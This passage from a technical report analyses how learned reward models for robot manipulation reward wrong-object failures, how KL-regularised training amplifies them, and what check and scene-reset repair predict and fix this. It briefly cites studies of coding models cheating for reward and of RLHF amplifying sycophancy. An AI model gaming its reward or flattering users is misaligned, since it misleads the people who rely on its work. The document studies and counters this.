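where A_wrong compares successes with wrong-object failures, A_other compares them with other failures, and λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 wrong-object failures among 424 failures, so λ was 0.17. A_other was .914, which gives

0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850.

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, A_wrong would have been zero, but A_all would still have been about .76. A_all depends heavily on which failures the test contains. A reward model would look accurate on a new robot that mostly flails, because flailing is easy to tell from success.

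Liang and colleagues conclude that the strongest reward models rank whole attempts well enough to select and filter them, but that training a policy requires more. On the drawer task, even filtering would have been risky. When Luo and colleagues scored 20,992 attempts by the second starting policy and policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

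Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer's scores averaged 0.75 for attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the average for every kind of attempt fell below 0.02. Robometer's scores therefore depended on the type of task but did not correctly reflect which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward's scores had the same error.

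### Which outcomes training makes more frequent

The reweighting formula from the discussion of controllable cues explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose that the starting policy produces attempt y with probability p₀(y) and the trained policy produces it with probability p(y). Training maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(y)] − β · KL(p‖p₀)

where r is the reward and E_p is an average over the trained policy's attempts. KL(p‖p₀), the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over those same attempts, measures how far the policy has moved. A smaller β makes moving cheaper and so allows stronger optimisation. Now define

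p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p‖p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) discuss this result for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole sequences of states.

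For a group of attempts c, such as wrong-object failures, the share P(c) changes with the strength of optimisation, 1/β, according to

d log P(c) / d(1/β) = (average reward of c) − (average reward of all attempts).

At the start of training, this is the same as the rule given earlier for a strong penalty. An outcome can satisfy it without scoring higher than success. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures scored 0.61, well above the overall average of 0.32.

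The formula only approximates the drawer training, which limited the size of each update and could create behaviour that the starting policy never produced. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Across eight Robometer training runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points.

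### An example with arm pose

The same arithmetic applies to an arm-pose failure like HOLD's. This invented example uses the drawer experiment's starting shares, but the high-scoring failure is an arm in position beside an object that has not moved.

With β at 0.5, the reward of 0.8 for success gives a weight of exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.95. The weights are 4.06 for the pose failure and 1.49 for other failures. Multiplying each weight by its starting share gives 0.852, 0.572 and 1.025, and dividing each product by their total gives the new shares. The table also shows results for stronger optimisation.

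| Outcome | Reward | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 17.2% | 34.8% | 59.0% | 90.0% |
| Arm in place, object unmoved | 0.7 | 14.1% | 23.4% | 29.3% | 10.0% |
| Other failure | 0.2 | 68.7% | 41.9% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The pose failure earns a reward of 0.70, well above the starting average of 0.37, so at first it and success both become more frequent while other failures become rarer. By β = 0.2, the average has risen to 0.70. Beyond that point the pose failure becomes less frequent, mainly because success replaces it. Stopping training early could therefore leave the robot with more pose failures than it had at the start.

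If the pose failure earned a reward of 0.8 and success earned 0.7, the pose failure would make up about 86% of attempts at β = 0.05, and success would fall to 14%. Luo and colleagues saw failures displace successes in this way in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Across 26 settings of the restricted experiments, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

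When optimisation is strong, an outcome's average reward can be a misleading guide to whether it becomes more common. Suppose that pose failures usually earn 0.1, but one in fifty earns 1.0. Their average is about 0.12, below the new overall average of 0.29, so weak optimisation makes them rarer. But at β = 0.05 they make up 47% of attempts, and almost all of these earn 1.0. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same result for language models that agree with users' false beliefs, where a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the effect of optimisation on how often the model agrees.

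### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. If training made the policy favour the decoy's position, it would stack the target less often. The relevant comparison was therefore of decoy stacks with target stacks rather than with all attempts.

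With a near-red decoy, Robometer scored stacks higher when the robot had taken the cube from the second of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. When the decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would produce more decoy stacks. Decoy stacks rose from 20% of attempts to 69% after training on Robometer, while training on true success eliminated them.

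Luo and colleagues then swapped the cubes. Decoy stacks now averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73, so the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would not become more common. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. If the researchers had compared decoy stacks with the average of 0.34 for all attempts, they would have wrongly predicted an increase.

A third test put the target in the first position and alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer scored blue stacks below 0.2 on average. Because the policy chose a position the same way for both decoys, the combined rewards favoured the target's position. Decoy stacks were again predicted not to increase, and they fell from 18% to zero. Success reached 84% or more in both unflagged placements.

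Luo and colleagues made all three predictions before training. The swap is especially convincing because it reversed the result with the same reward model, cubes and starting policy.

### A check before training

The rule leads to a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenes without training it.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can watch the videos.
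3. Score every attempt with the reward intended for training.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more frequent.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so step 4 uses the average of all attempts. On the stacking task, step 4 uses the average of target stacks. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

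| Task and reward | Wrong-object average | Comparison average | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% to 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% to 20% |
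| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% to 0% |

The prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues fully trained the policy, including the mixed-decoy test and two tests of a repaired reward. They made seven of the predictions before training. The nine studies are not independent, since they cover only two tasks and several start from the same policy. The check was also correct on real video from the starting policy's hardware trials, where wrong-object failures averaged .59, compared with .10 across all trials.

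The check can detect a failure only if it already occurs in the first attempts and someone has thought to label it. Choosing the right comparison group also requires some understanding of the policy, as the cube swap showed.

It also does not predict when a failure will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained coding models that could earn rewards by cheating on programming problems, and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach that step sooner, and the timing changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. A simulator that learned from ten training runs of a smaller model predicted the median step for new training set-ups with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting the timing therefore took data from earlier training runs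 as well as first attempts.

### Putting the other objects back

Training more gently does not remove the problem. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also considered subtracting the score for an instruction that named the upper drawer, but the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

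The method that worked changes the images before the reward model scores them:

1. Save the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer receives.
2. In each saved state, return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. Leave the robot and the named objects as they were.
3. Render the frames again and score them with the original instruction.

If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still shut. The average score of wrong-object failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check no longer predicts an increase in them. In training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. On the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82% in the placement where Robometer had favoured the decoy,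 and decoy stacks disappeared. On the real robot, the new drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

Rendering the images again without moving any objects did not help. In three stacking runs with this control, the robot stacked the decoy in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts. The improvement therefore came from putting the objects back.

A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved more than 1 mm. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

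The repair works without outcome labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore each scene, so a robot training directly in a kitchen could not use it in this form.

### Extending the check to arm pose and camera view

Luo and colleagues did not test embodiment cues, so we can only infer that their check applies to a new body. Their repair does give a hint about arm pose. In a wrong-object failure after the reset, the arm makes the motion of opening a drawer, but no drawer moves. These failures score 0.19 on average, about the same as other failures, which suggests that Robometer gave little reward for this arm's motion alone. But the arm was at the wrong drawer, so this does not show how Robometer would score the same motion at the right drawer if that drawer stayed shut.

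To apply the check, a researcher would first need to define the new failures and label them in the first attempts. A pose-only failure might be one where the gripper ends within 3 cm of its usual position in successful attempts but the drawer moves less than 5 mm. A view-only failure might be one where the gripper lines up with the target in the reward camera's image but is actually more than 5 cm away. The labels would have to come from the simulator, joint and object sensors, or a person with a second view, because the failure might not be visible from the reward camera alone.

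The starting policy would also have to run on the new body and produce enough of these failures for a reliable average. If pose-only failures made up 1% of 512 attempts, there would be only about five to score. Liang and colleagues found that real robot policies rarely produce clear cases of motion without its intended effect. A researcher could stage such cases by moving the arm into place beside a closed drawer. Scoring them would show whether the reward is too high, but not how often the policy would reach that pose during training.

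How often the robot hovers also depends on the comparison group. If the new robot mostly flails, even the moderate credit for closeness that Schroeder and colleagues observed in several reward models could exceed the group's average and make hovering more frequent. If the robot already opens the drawer in most attempts, the same credit could fall below the average.

The check cannot detect a fixed cue such as gripper colour, because the new robot uses the same gripper in every attempt. Measuring that leakage still requires matched images. For view-only failures, a researcher could score the same attempts from two cameras, as in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, and run the check on each set of scores. This would show whether such a failure scores above the average from only one camera.

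The repair would also need a different reset, because the original leaves the arm where it ended up. One option is to return the arm to its starting pose in every frame and leave the objects where they are. An attempt that moved only the arm would then look like one in which nothing happened. But a drawer opening with no hand near it would be unlike the reward model's training data, so successful attempts might lose their reward too.

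Earlier attempts to remove the arm from the image had mixed results. *ROLL* (2020) kept only the target object when computing the reward, because the arm's position distorted rewards based on the whole image. Chang and colleagues warned that painting out the hand or gripper also removes information about where it is relative to the objects. *VIEW* (2024) reported that WHIRL, an earlier method that painted out both the person and the robot, still sometimes gave a high reward when the robot had not moved the object. A reset of the arm would therefore need to pass the same check on the first attempts before anyone trained a robot with it.
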